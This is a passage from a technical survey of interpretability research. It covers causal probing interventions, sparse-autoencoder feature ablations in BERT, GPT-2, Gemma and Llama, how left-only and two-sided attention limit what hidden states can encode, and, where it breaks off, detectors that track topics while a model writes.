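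Replacing a property's value seems to work better than removing it. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared the two in BERT, using sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door". They judged each modified state with separate probes that had played no part in the intervention. *Completeness* measures how close the probe for the target property comes to the intended result. *Selectivity*, in yet another sense of the word, measures how little the probe for an unrelated property changes:

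$$\text{selectivity} = 1 - \frac{\text{change in the probe's probabilities}}{\text{largest possible change}}$$

Suppose an intervention should make the subject, "boy", look plural. If the probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.8, completeness is 0.8. If the probability of "plural" from the probe for the other noun, "keys", drops from 0.9 to 0.6, it has changed by 0.3 out of a possible 0.9, so selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9, or about 0.67. No method did well on both measures in every layer, and the removal methods were far less reliable than those that switched the value.

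*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, a 2026 paper, reports perfect completeness for a newer method on Llama 3 8B and Pythia-70m. But completeness is measured from a probe's output on the changed state, which doesn't guarantee that the model treats the state the same way.

### A truth probe and its features

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features most aligned with a probe are the ones the model uses. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer incorrectly, then asked it whether factual statements about cities, inventors, chemical elements and similar subjects were true. The probe was a single direction in the hidden state after layer 20 at the last prompt token. It separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98.

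The researchers ranked the 16,384 features of a public SAE in two ways. The first ranking used the alignment between a feature's direction and the probe's. The second used the model's margin, which is its score for "True" minus its score for "False", and measured how fast the margin changes when the feature's weight changes very slightly:

$$\text{alignment} = |w \cdot d_i| \qquad\qquad \text{sensitivity} = \text{average of } \left|\frac{\partial\,\text{margin}}{\partial a_i}\right|$$

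The two top-100 lists had 12 features in common. That is about 20 times more than chance would produce, but still only 12 percent.

Next, the researchers removed features and counted how often the answer flipped. Removing 16 of the features near the top of both lists ("shared" features) flipped 13 percent of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 percent. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's own score much more than removing the shared ones (a relative change of 0.24 against 0.05), as in the two-dimensional example.

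The random control matched the number of features but not their strength, so the 1 percent is less informative than it looks. The features most aligned with the probe are a better comparison. Removing the top 16 of them took away 13.9 percent of the state's length, while removing the shared features took away only 5.7 percent but flipped twice as many answers. The size of the disturbance therefore can't explain why removing the shared features flipped more answers.

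When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed. Shared features flipped 12.2 percent of answers, probe-only features 8.5 percent and random ones 1.0 percent. The order stayed the same, but the probe-only features clearly had some influence.

Removing 16 shared features in a test on 800 statements changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four from "False" to "True". One reason is that the model had originally answered "True" 710 times and "False" only 90 times. But 12 percent of the "True" answers flipped, compared with 4 percent of the "False" ones. The researchers attribute this difference to the shared features pushing the margin towards "True". For example, if the features contribute +1.0 to a margin of +0.4, removing them leaves a margin of −0.6, and the answer becomes "False". If the answer was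 already "False", removing them only makes the margin more negative. The share of factually correct answers fell from 40 to 33 percent, so the removal did not make the model more honest.

Removing 96 shared features flipped 31 percent of answers, the highest rate, but removing all 126 flipped only 10 percent because the lowest-ranked ones pushed the margin the other way. Removing a large group can therefore have little effect even when it contains features with strong effects that cancel out.

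The paper also compared other ways of choosing 16 features:

| Removed from the state | Answers flipped (%) | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 random features | 0.8 | 0.002 |
| 16 features with the highest sensitivity | 5.4 | 0.055 |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1 | 0.164 |
| 16 shared features | 12.1 | 0.049 |
| 16 features chosen by alignment and activity | 17.6 | 0.399 |

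The last set, which takes into account how active each feature is, changed both the probe's score and the answers the most. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1 percent of answers, so that direction does influence the answer, although the paper's title suggests that the model ignores what the probe can decode. The attempt to identify the important features from the angle between two vectors failed because it didn't account for how active the features are.

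These results show that this shortcut can fail in a realistic setting, but not how often it does, because they come from one model, one layer, one SAE and one task. Results varied a lot even within this task, as removing shared features flipped 24 percent of answers about Spanish translations but none in two of the twelve categories.

### Ten features for names

Researchers often pick the features that respond most selectively to a concept. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, tested whether these features also have the largest effect. The task was Makelov and colleagues' sentence completion, in which GPT-2 Small has to name Mary, not John, as the person who gets the drink. Munigety trained a small SAE on layer 9 and found features that are very active when a particular name is the right answer and barely active when it is the wrong one.

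Removing one such feature reduced the model's preference for the right name by 0.67 on average, from a starting value of about 3.8, and hardly affected prompts with other answers. So the features do matter, each for its own name. But across the top ten, greater selectivity went with a smaller effect (r = −0.56):

| Name | Selectivity (ratio of average activations) | Drop in preference after removal |
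|---|---|---|
| Sid | 321.5 | 0.34 |
| Eve | 165.2 | 0.30 |
| Adam | 80.2 | 0.52 |
| Jane | 18.8 | 1.16 |
| James | 14.2 | 0.64 |
| Carol | 13.9 | 0.60 |
| David | 11.3 | 0.56 |
| Tom | 10.4 | 1.01 |
| Mary | 8.8 | 0.97 |
| Dan | 5.3 | 0.41 |

Ten features are too few to establish this. A correlation at least this strong, in either direction, would arise about 9 percent of the time if the two quantities were unrelated. The correlation also depends entirely on Sid, Eve and Adam. Among the other seven features, it is about +0.49.

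The ratio is sensitive to small changes because it divides by a number close to zero. A feature that averages 32 for the right answer and 0.1 for the wrong one has a ratio of 320. If the second number were 3, the ratio would be about 11, although the feature would separate the two cases nearly as well. The measured effects also vary between Munigety's experiments. Removing Sid's feature lowered the preference by 0.34 in this one and by 0.85 in another. The table is a good reason not to assume that the most selective feature is the most important, but it is weak evidence for the opposite rule.

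Munigety also rewrote the prompts in the form "After Mary and John arrived at the store, it was John who handed a drink to". The ten features were still strongly active, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42, and for Sid it fell to 0.08. A feature can therefore remain a reliable sign of a name in a new context even though the model uses it much less.

### Features for single words

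*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies but has a narrower focus, covering only features that respond to one word and its variants. These features are simple enough that the effect of removing one is easy to predict, since the model's score for that word should fall.

They removed features that respond to a single word, one at a time and wherever they were active, in five models and with three families of SAEs. Each feature had a control from the same SAE that was not specific to one word and whose average activation was within a factor of two of the feature's. In 178 of 208 layers, removing the features lowered their words' scores more than removing the controls did, after correction for the number of tests.

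The controls were matched for strength, unlike the random features in the truth-probe study. But as in Liu and Deng's test, there was no particular reason to expect a random feature to affect the word in question. Cho and colleagues therefore also used controls whose directions were equally aligned with word vectors, and the difference remained significant in eight of the nine cases they tested.

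The effects are mostly small. In Gemma-2-2B with GemmaScope SAEs, the average drop was 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers, which lowers the word's odds by about 2 percent, and 0.26 in the last quarter, which lowers them by about 23 percent. The drop was larger for numbers and digits (0.52 on average, across models) and only 0.06 for ordinary nouns.

Removing a feature from a late layer mostly changed the output directly, while removing one from an early layer had little effect on the word's final score but changed its score in the intermediate layers. The total change in those layers was 4 to 16 times as large as for a late removal. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because an early change passes through more layers.

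This test measures the model's score for the feature's own word as the *next* token. A feature for "New" could matter much more for predicting "York" than for repeating "New", and the test would miss that effect.

How much a feature seems to matter also depends on the SAE. In Gemma-3-1B, the effect was significant in 18 of 25 layers with BatchTopK SAEs but in only 9 of 26 with GemmaScope. With LlamaScope SAEs, on two Llama-based models, the word stayed close to its original rank 96 to 98 percent of the time after the removal, compared with 62 to 71 percent for GemmaScope on Gemma 2. The paper attributes this difference to how the developers trained the SAEs, but the LlamaScope results come from different language models, which could also explain it. In the Gemma-3-1B comparison only the SAEs differ, so it is enough to show that the choice of SAE affects how much the model appears to need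 a feature.

### Grammatical number, from noun to verb

Solinsky and Pakhomov followed one property through a whole model, using their swaps of feature values between matching singular and plural sentences. They measured each swap on a scale that runs from the plural sentence to the singular one:

$$\text{strength} = \frac{B_{\text{after swap}} - B_{\text{plural}}}{B_{\text{singular}} - B_{\text{plural}}}$$

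*B* is the model's preference for singular over plural verbs, combined across 367 pairs such as "is" and "are". Suppose *B* is −1 for "The dogs in the park" and 2 for "The dog in the park". If the swap raises *B* for the plural sentence to 0.5, the strength is 0.5.

In Pythia-70m, plural features first appear in the noun's starting vector. The first MLP block turns them into further plural features, and attention copies the information to the last token, either directly or through the token just after the noun. There, late features lower the scores of singular verbs and raise those of plural verbs. Lowering the singular scores matters more, which suggests that the model treats the singular as the default and marks only the plural.

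This would explain why removing plurality works better than adding it. For sentences such as "The dogs that the woman sees", swapping the strongest starting feature moved the preference 64 percent of the way towards the singular, but only 21 percent of the way towards the plural. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 56 and 26 percent. In Llama 3.1 8B, the asymmetry was reversed, at 46 and 69 percent. However, Solinsky and Pakhomov found almost only plural features in all three models, which gives their idea of a singular default some support in Llama as well.

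These percentages can add up to more than 100, so they are not shares of a total. Eight starting features in Pythia had strengths of 20 to 64 percent for the same kind of sentence, which add up to 360 percent. This is probably because their directions overlap, so changing one feature also changes part of what the others represent.

The strongest evidence that Pythia uses these features comes from a case where they make an error more likely. In "The boys that the mother", the next verb should agree with "mother", but the model copies a plural signal from "boys" to every token of the clause, which makes a plural verb more likely. When the researchers removed this signal from the last token, the model's preference for singular verbs increased.

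The same study shows why random controls matter. The researchers also trained SAEs on queries and keys, the two sets of vectors that attention uses to determine which tokens to draw on. Removing a single query feature weakened one important link between noun and verb by more than half in 11.04 percent of cases, but removing random directions did so in 11.62 percent, so the researchers abandoned these SAEs. Without the random control, about 113 features would have looked relevant.

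### Countries and what the model knows about them

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) changed whole groups of features at once. They collected the most active features in each layer of Gemma 2 2B while it answered questions such as what the capital of China is. They linked features in neighbouring layers whose activations rose and fell together across the prompt, and dropped features active on more than 1 percent of ordinary text. This left separate groups, including one for China, one for Nigeria and one for capital cities.

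Removing the China group from the question about China's capital replaced "Beijing" with "Madrid", "Warsaw" and "Rome". The model still named a capital but no longer had the information that the country was China. Removing the capital group instead made words such as "China" more likely and lowered the probability of "Beijing" from 97 to 6 percent.

They then removed one group and strengthened another. With China removed and Nigeria strengthened, the model answered "Abuja" when asked for China's capital and "English" when asked for its language. Because the answer changed with the question, the Nigeria group must supply the country and not one particular answer. The researchers did the same with translations and with changes to verbs, such as forming the past tense:

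| Task | New concept (%) | New relation (%) | Both new (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96 | 93 | 90 |
| Translating words | 75 | 98 | 64 |
| Changing verbs | 48 | 23 | 19 |

The percentages show how often the model gave the answer that fits the new concept or relation. For countries, using only the most influential feature for each concept or relation reduced the three figures to 83, 83 and 75 percent, so the groups capture something that one feature does not. The groups were also fairly specific. Removing country groups left accuracy on unrelated questions between 93 and 100 percent, but removing verb groups reduced it to between 63 and 73 percent.

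Steering towards the past tense of "sink" had a weak effect, and the model sometimes produced "sought" or "slid" instead. The group the researchers had taken for "sink" may have represented words that begin with *s*.

Some of the success depends on the researchers' choices. They selected and combined groups partly by hand, guided by the effects of removal, and tuned how much to strengthen them. They also tested the groups on differently worded questions, which reduces the risk that these choices fit only the original prompts. Deng and colleagues compared the groups with single features rather than with random groups of equal strength, but a random disturbance seems unlikely to produce "Abuja" for one question and "English" for another.

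### Why the absence of an effect is hard to interpret

If nothing changes after an ablation, the model may still have the same information elsewhere in the state. Munigety suggests this because GPT-2 Small was still right on 98 percent of prompts after 15 name features were removed. That test is weaker than it sounds, because each feature mainly affects one name, so only one or two of the 15 are likely to matter for any given prompt. Lowering a preference of nearly 4 by 0.67 would rarely change the answer, even if the information were nowhere else in the state.

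Cho and colleagues' results for LlamaScope are better evidence. They measured the word's rank at the same layer immediately after the removal, before later layers could compensate, and the rank had barely changed. The rest of the state must already have supported the same word.

Later layers can also restore what researchers remove. When the Anthropic researchers swapped word directions, they had to hold coordinates fixed in later layers to prevent this. Deng and colleagues' feature groups partly avoid the problem because some span nearly all of the model's layers.

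Ablating a feature may also remove too little of the concept. Suppose a state contains a concept at strength 3, but the sparse code gives its feature a weight of 2. Subtracting the feature leaves a third of the concept in place, which may be enough to produce the model's original behaviour. In the truth-probe study, the SAE's reconstruction missed about a fifth of the state by a normalised squared measure, and ablation doesn't change that part. Training a new probe on the modified states, as Elazar and colleagues did after every round, can show whether the property is still decodable. Replacing the whole state with its reconstruction, as Deng and colleagues did at every layer, doesn't solve the problem, because it adds the SAE's errors to the effect of the ablation.

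The feature may also be the wrong one, like the inert features in Bal's toy model. A null result is therefore evidence only that the model does not use that feature in that context. Researchers would have to remove the property completely to conclude that the model does not use it at all.

### Why a large effect can mislead

Thorough removal can instead damage the rest of the state. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that more powerful interventions may be more complete but may also do more of this damage. For example, removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions eliminates grammatical relations, but it also eliminates nearly everything else.

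Large effects can also come from states that never occur in ordinary use. The Pythia feature, for example, produces plural verbs when set high, although the model doesn't use it for that agreement. Even setting a feature to zero can create an abnormal state. Munigety's name features average 30 to 52 when their name is the right answer, so a value of zero would hardly ever occur in GPT-2 Small on such a prompt.

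Checking that the output is coherent is of limited use, because Tiwari and colleagues counted any "True" or "False" as coherent, and a badly disturbed model could still answer "False" every time. Their other measurements are more reassuring, since removing the shared features changed the model's next-token probabilities only slightly, and the larger disturbance flipped fewer answers.

Swapping in a feature's value from a matching sentence is a better safeguard, because each feature then stays within its normal range. The combination of features can still be unusual, since the rest of the state still describes the original sentence. Researchers can also make a random change of the same size to see how much of the effect comes from disturbance alone. Predicting a specific new answer helps too, because a damaged model can be wrong in many ways but will rarely give the predicted answer.

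## The same token decoded with and without access to later words

Someone who decodes a hidden state can usually see the whole text, but a left-only model computes that state only from the text up to and including that token. Liu and Han wrote a short paragraph that shows how much this can matter. In it, a woman called Maya stops at a bank to deposit a cheque and later sits on the grassy bank of a river. She reflects that the same word has followed her all day, first a bank with counters and vaults, "then a bank of earth".

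Liu and Han ran the paragraph through GPT-2 Small and listed the five strongest ICA components (directions with unusually non-Gaussian scores) at each "bank". This is a selection from their lists, with layers numbered from 0:

| Layer | "stopped at the bank" | "the grassy bank" | "first a bank" | "then a bank" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | Bank or mortgage, place, letter B | The same | The same | The same |
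| 0 | Security or finance, school, company | Security or finance, town, water | Security or finance, company, water | Security or finance, company, water |
| 4 | Financial, building | Place name, building | Building, financial, company name | Building, financial, company name |
| 8 | Financial, building, currency | Water, financial, building | Financial, building, water | Building, financial, repetition |
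| 10 | Department, investment, dollar sign | Crouching or sitting, body movement, area | Department, investment, area | Product or organisation, area, department, investment |

The starting vectors are identical because they depend only on the token. The only words before the first "bank" are "Maya stopped at the", and the cheque and the cash come later. Finance components still rank highest in the middle layers, so the opening words are enough to favour the money sense.

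The second "bank" follows text about a river and comes right after the word "grassy". The components listed there describe a scene with water, a place and, by layer 10, someone sitting down, but no single component stands for a river bank. At the third "bank", finance returns to the lists, but "water" stays in several layers because of the earlier sentences.

The finance components in the fourth column fit the text just before this token, which was about counters, accounts and vaults. Liu and Han point out that the model had not yet processed "of earth" when it computed this state. A reader who knows that this bank is made of earth could easily mistake the components for an error by the model or the decoding method.

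That rules out any influence from "of earth", but it doesn't fully explain the finance components. A careful reader could guess the river sense before the sentence ends, from the earlier statement that one word followed Maya all day and the contrast implied by "first ... then". GPT-2 Small had the same clues but seems to have made little use of them. Part of the finance reading may also come from the word "bank" itself, since "financial" is among the five strongest components at layers 6 and 8 even for the grassy bank.

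### Texts that begin alike

The limit on the fourth "bank" applies to every left-only model. Suppose two texts have the same first *k* tokens and then diverge. Their starting vectors agree at those *k* positions. In the first layer, each of these positions draws only on itself and earlier positions, which are the same in both texts. The states therefore still agree after that layer, and the same reasoning applies to every later one:

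$$x_{1:k} = x'_{1:k} \;\Rightarrow\; h_j^{\ell} = h_j'^{\,\ell} \quad \text{for every position } j \le k \text{ and every layer } \ell$$

Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them*, give the example of "the bank of the river" and "the bank to save money". A model that uses only the current and earlier words has the same hidden state at "bank" in both phrases, because the text up to that point is identical. Likewise, its state at "deer" is the same whether the next word is "was" or "were".

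Any decoder that reads only this state, whether a probe, a dictionary or a lens, must give the same answer for both texts. If the right answers differ, it gets one right and one wrong, so it scores exactly 50 percent on a balanced set of such pairs, regardless of the model's size or how well the decoder is trained.

If one sense is more common than the other, a decoder can do better by guessing. The best possible accuracy is

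$$\text{best accuracy} = \sum_{p} P(p)\,\max_{s} P(s \mid p)$$

where *p* runs over the possible beginnings and *s* over the senses. If "the bank" refers to money in 80 percent of the texts that begin this way, a decoder that always answers "money" is right 80 percent of the time. It has learned which sense is common but can't tell which one a particular text goes on to use.

Balanced pairs therefore also help catch experimental errors. If a decoder for a left-only model reliably scores above 50 percent on them, it must be getting information from somewhere other than the state, perhaps because someone read the wrong token position or gave the decoder the full text.

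The model stores the later evidence at later tokens. Liu and Han traced one layer-6 financial component across the sentence about Maya's cheque. It became active around "bank" and stayed active near "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". It stayed close to zero in a sentence about studying at a library. Someone who wants to know which sense of "bank" the model represents should therefore decode a token after the clue.

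With two-sided attention, a later word can affect the state at "bank" from the first layer on, so the argument no longer applies. Ait Hou and Hwa's results for two-sided models showed that a state may still not clearly represent the information that later words provide.

### How a sense develops across layers

Even when the clue comes first, the state reflects it only after several layers. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, followed this process in three left-only models. They put ambiguous words into pairs of sentences, such as one about a grizzly bear and one about someone who couldn't bear her grief. At each layer, they measured the cosine distance between the word's two states (0 if they point the same way). They also used the logit lens to compare the next-word predictions each state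 implied.

In a second experiment, they copied the word's state from one sentence into the other and let the model run on. They then counted how many of the ten most likely next words matched those of the sentence the state came from. The table gives results for words with unrelated meanings, with the overlap averaged over both directions of the swap:

| Model | Distance: early, middle, late layers | Overlap after swap (%): early, middle, late layers |
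|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.07, 0.22, 0.17 | 34, 78, 97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48, 0.55, 0.48 | 31, 76, 96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38, 0.63, 0.42 | 24, 68, 95 |

The states were furthest apart in the middle layers and moved closer again in the late ones, but the predictions kept diverging to the end. Comparing late states by cosine similarity would therefore underestimate how differently the model treats the two words. Scott and colleagues did not train probes, so a linear classifier might still separate the senses easily in the late layers.

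The swap results for late layers are weaker evidence than they look, because the model computes its next-word prediction from the final state at the same position. Replacing a state near the end will therefore almost inevitably produce the other sentence's prediction. The middle layers are more informative because the network does more processing after the swap. An overlap of 68 to 78 percent there means the word's state already carries most of what determines the next word.

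The distances reflect more than word sense. In "The bank of the river was muddy", the state at "bank" is computed from only "The bank", so it can't reflect the river. The list also includes "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs", where the state at "pen" must be identical because the sentences are the same up to that word. Other pairs differ in the word's position and grammar as well as its sense.

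As a control, Scott and colleagues compared the same word in reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In Llama's middle layers, the median distance was 0.22, compared with 0.55 for the ambiguous words, so position and grammatical role explain only part of the larger distance. A better control would use a word in the same sense in two unrelated sentences, since the reordered sentences share their vocabulary.

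### A race between layers

A left-only model can use an earlier clue to work out the right sense of a word and still answer wrongly. *Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) gives the example of a man who is going fishing and walks over to the bank. Asked whether he can make an ATM transaction there, a model may answer yes. The paper attributes this error to two processes that run in parallel through the layers. While the state at "bank" takes in the clue about fishing, the tokens of the question take in information from "bank". If they do so too early, they get a state in which the sense is still unsettled.

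They tested this mainly on Gemma-2-9b, using short prompts with a clue, an ambiguous word and a question about its sense. Each question had two versions, one whose correct answer was "yes" and one whose correct answer was "no", and the model had to get both right. Placing random Wikipedia sentences around the clue made the model much less accurate.

Several measurements suggested that the model stops retrieving information from "bank" about halfway through its layers. Later tokens attended most to the ambiguous word in the middle layers, and the logit lens could distinguish successful answers from failed ones starting around layer 20. When the researchers blocked attention to the clue in groups of five layers, accuracy fell only if the blocked layers were in the first half.

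To see at which layer the word's sense became available, they inserted the word's hidden state into a separate prompt that asked the model to describe it. The distracting sentences delayed the first correct description by several layers. The descriptions were also correct less often when the model got the question wrong.

The strongest evidence comes from moving states between layers. When researchers took the ambiguous word's state from the second half of the network and put it back at an earlier layer of the same run, the model gave more correct answers. The improvement was similar when they held the state fixed until it reached its original layer, so passing through the same layers twice was not necessary.

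A case counted as a success if any combination of layers worked, which favours the method. Adding random noise at many layers, with 20 attempts per layer, helped far less, so the number of attempts can't explain the result.

Decoding a single state at layer 30 may correctly give "river bank", but that sense appears too late to affect the answer because the question tokens stop attending to that position near layer 20.

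### Names and words that span several tokens

The same restriction affects where a model can store facts about a named thing. In "Space Needle", the state at "Space" can't reliably contain facts about the Seattle tower, because the next word might be "Station" or "Jam". Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, build on earlier findings that this information collects at the name's last token. They add that there are exceptions. For instance, a model may already have enough information to identify the Eiffel Tower after "The" and the first two pieces of "Eiffel".

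They trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to recover the current token and nearby ones from a hidden state. The probes worked well in the early layers at most positions. But at the last token of a name or of a word split into several tokens, accuracy dropped sharply within those layers, both for that token and for the ones before it. They suggest that the model overwrites the pieces as it forms a representation of the whole, for example replacing the representations of "Star" and "Wars" with one of the film.

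The probes show only that one kind of linear reading stops working, so "erasure" may be too strong a word. The drop is also an unreliable guide to what the model treats as a unit. When the researchers used it to find multi-token units in Wikipedia articles, split words and names made up 44.9 percent of the sequences found for Llama-2-7b, but only about 5 percent of those found for Llama-3-8b. Some of the others were plausible units too, such as set phrases. Even so, the last token is still the best place to read a name or a split word.

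### Giving the model the text twice

A left-only model can use the words that follow a token if the text appears twice in its input. In "the bank of the river the bank of the river", the first "of the river" comes before the second "bank", so attention can reach it from there. The hidden state at the first "bank" still can't use those words.

*Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) calls this method echo embeddings. An embedding here is a vector that represents a whole text, usually the average of its tokens' last-layer states. Search engines compare these vectors to find texts with similar meanings. In the paper's example, "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" and "She loves summer for the warm evenings" have the same first half, which makes their averages too similar.

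One test of whether repetition helps used sentences with the same first half and a second half that either kept or changed the meaning. Only the states from the first half were averaged. When Mistral-7B reads each sentence once, these averages are identical because the model has not yet seen the second half. When it read each sentence twice, the average from the second reading of the original was usually closer to that of the paraphrase than to that of the sentence with a different meaning. Since the averaged words were the same, the difference must have come from the second half.

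A second test checked whether repetition improves embeddings in general or only when the meaning depends on later words. When the first halves of the sentences differed in meaning, single and repeated readings both did well. When only the second halves differed, the single reading did poorly and repetition helped.

On MTEB, a large collection of embedding tasks, repetition improved scores by more than 9 percent without further training. Training the model specifically for embeddings reduced the advantage to about 0.7 percent. These scores measure averages over many states, so they are only indirect evidence about decoding one token.

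Liu and colleagues tested Llama 2's hidden states for single words on the Word in Context dataset, where the task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. They answered "same" if the cosine similarity between the word's two hidden states was above a threshold. They chose the threshold on 638 pairs and tested it on another 1,400.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Nouns (%) | Verbs (%) | Best layer |
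|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, one reading | 63.6 | 66.8 | 58.7 | 11 of 32 |
| Llama 2, second of two readings | 68.1 | 72.7 | 65.6 | 8 of 32 |
| Llama 2, prompt asking for the meaning | 72.7 | 74.5 | 72.1 | 21 of 32 |
| BERT-large, one reading | 71.0 | 70.7 | 71.5 | 22 of 24 |

Random guessing gives 50 percent, and people score about 80. Repeating the text raised Llama's accuracy by 4.5 points overall and by 6.9 points on verbs, which had the lowest accuracy when the text appeared once. In the data, 19.2 percent of verbs come at the very start of a sentence, compared with 14.3 percent of nouns. The hidden state for a word in that position has no context when the text appears only once.

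BERT-large has two-sided attention and only 336 million parameters, yet it did slightly better than the repeated text. The prompt did better still, but with 1,400 test pairs, its 1.7-point lead over BERT could easily be chance. The prompt method also reads a different token, the colon after a request for the word's meaning. Its score therefore depends partly on how well Llama answers the request, which makes it weaker evidence of what the state at the word contains.

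In Llama, decoding from the word itself works best in layers well before the end, which fits Scott and colleagues' finding that the two states of an ambiguous word move closer together again in late layers. Liu and colleagues also decoded the token just before the word in the second reading. Accuracy for that token kept rising with depth and reached a similar level, presumably because by then the model was predicting the word it had already seen.

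When the phrase is repeated, decoding the second "bank" may show what the model can infer from the complete phrase. It doesn't show what the model had inferred at the first "bank", whose state it used to predict the next word. Repetition therefore suits search and classification, but explaining why a model continued a text in a certain way requires the original state.

### Sparse features in diffusion language models

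BERT and Llama differ in age, size and much else. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison for sparse dictionaries. The researchers studied two diffusion language models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B. These models start with masked positions, fill in some of them, and repeat this until the text is complete. At every step they can use the visible words on both sides of a masked position. For comparison, the researchers trained SAEs on two left-only models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B.

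All the SAEs had about 16,000 features, used a TopK rule, and were trained on the same collection of text. The SAEs for Dream and Qwen were applied at the same layer numbers, as were those for LLaDA and LLaMA.

For the diffusion models, the researchers trained one SAE on masked positions and another on visible ones, because a visible token's state contains the word as well as its context. A masked token's state can't contain the word, so anything specific in it must come from the words around it.

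Replacing hidden states with the SAE's reconstruction usually made the left-only models predict worse, as expected. In Dream's early layers, it instead lowered the prediction loss when few features were active. The same happened in LLaDA, but the effect was absent or much weaker in the left-only models.

A perfect reconstruction would leave the loss unchanged, so a lower loss means that the SAE altered the state in a way that happened to help, not that the dictionary describes the state better. The SAE may have removed variation that interferes with predicting masked words, but other explanations fit too. The two kinds of model also have different losses, since Dream's covers only masked words and Qwen's covers the next word at every position.

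Wang and colleagues then steered the models by adding feature directions while they generated text. Their score adds the increase in the target concept to 0.3 times the relative improvement in fluency, measured by perplexity:

| SAE | Layer 1 | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 14 | Layer 23 | Layer 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.15 | −0.02 |
| Dream, visible positions | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
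| Dream, masked positions | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

One of the Dream SAEs scored best at every layer except 14. The paper describes the advantage in deep layers as typically two- to tenfold, but Dream's best score at layer 23 is only 1.6 times Qwen's, and at layer 27 Qwen's score is negative, so the ratio is meaningless. The researchers also steered Dream more, adding the direction at all its positions in each of 30 steps, whereas they steered Qwen in a single left-to-right pass. This repetition may partly explain Dream's higher scores.

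The study shows that SAEs can find usable features in two-sided models, but it doesn't establish how much two-sided attention contributes to the differences, because the models also had different training objectives and each SAE learned its own dictionary, which can vary for reasons unrelated to attention.

### Separating attention from training

Matched models remove some of these differences. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) introduces five pairs of models, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. Each pair has one two-sided and one left-only model with the same architecture, data and training recipe. Their training objectives still differ, since the two-sided model predicts masked words and the left-only model predicts the next word.

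A model's initial training objective can still affect its performance after further training on a different one. In *Seq vs Seq*, a left-only model with 1 billion parameters received further training on masked words, but a two-sided model with 400 million parameters was still better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) reports that training first on next words and then on masked words works better than training on masked words alone.

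Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, compared the hidden states of two copies of a model with two-sided attention, which lets each token use the words before and after it. Both copies were trained further on the same medical texts. One predicted masked words throughout, while the other temporarily switched to left-only attention and next-word prediction before switching back. Both therefore ended with the same architecture and two-sided attention.

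The researchers compared the copies layer by layer with a similarity measure that is 1 when two sets of states have the same structure. As a control, they compared two copies that had both predicted masked words but started from different random seeds. In the first eight layers, the temporary switch changed the states more than nine times as much as changing the seed did. Averaged over all layers, the two differences were close, at 56.5 and 49.7 percent.

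They also trained probes to detect whether someone had inserted a medical fact into a long document, using the state of a special token that summarises the text. Accuracy was 62.2 percent for the copy that had switched and 51.6 percent for the other. The second figure is close to guessing, and it fell to 43 percent for the longest documents, so these results are noisy. Still, both copies could attend to the whole document during probing, so any real difference between them must come from training. Comparing ordinary two-sided and left-only models would mix that difference with the effect of seeing later words.

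One way to isolate the effect of attention to later words would be to train two models to predict masked words and allow only one to attend to later words. Training both on next-word prediction instead would not work, because the model with two-sided attention could copy the next word from its input. Researchers would then train several dictionaries of the same size for each model to measure how much the readings vary by chance.

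The test sentences should include pairs with the same beginning and different endings, such as "the bank of the river" and "the bank to save money". The left-only model has to score 50 percent on these. Pairs with the clue before the ambiguous word would serve as a control. If the two-sided model also did much better on those, something other than access to later words would have to be the cause.

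A simpler test needs only one model and one dictionary. A diffusion model such as Dream can process the same text twice, once in full and once with every word after "bank" masked. The meaning decoded at "bank" might change from money to river. Since the weights and the dictionary stay the same, the later words must have caused the change. Such a model is also trained on masked text, although a long run of masks may be unusual.

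### Monitoring a text while the model writes it

In some applications, the later words don't exist yet. In *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, Mallagundla and Patel (2026) built detectors that label the topic of each token while a model is writing. A company could use one to notice when its billing assistant starts giving legal advice. The detectors can use only the current token and earlier ones, a restriction that Mallagundla and Patel call "causal".

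With left-only attention, a token gets the same hidden state whether the model reads a finished text in one pass (prefill) or generates that text one token at a time (decode). Developers can therefore train a detector on finished texts and run it during generation. With two-sided attention, each new word could change all the earlier states, and the detector would have to process them again.

Mallagundla and Patel had a language model write 10,000 conversations about seven topics, such as finance, healthcare and customer service, and label where each topic began and ended. They ran these through Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters and took SAE features from ten late layers. They then trained three types of detector to predict the topics from these features: a recurrent network that carries a summary of the past forward, a convolutional network that covers the last 379 tokens, and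 a small transformer with left-only attention.

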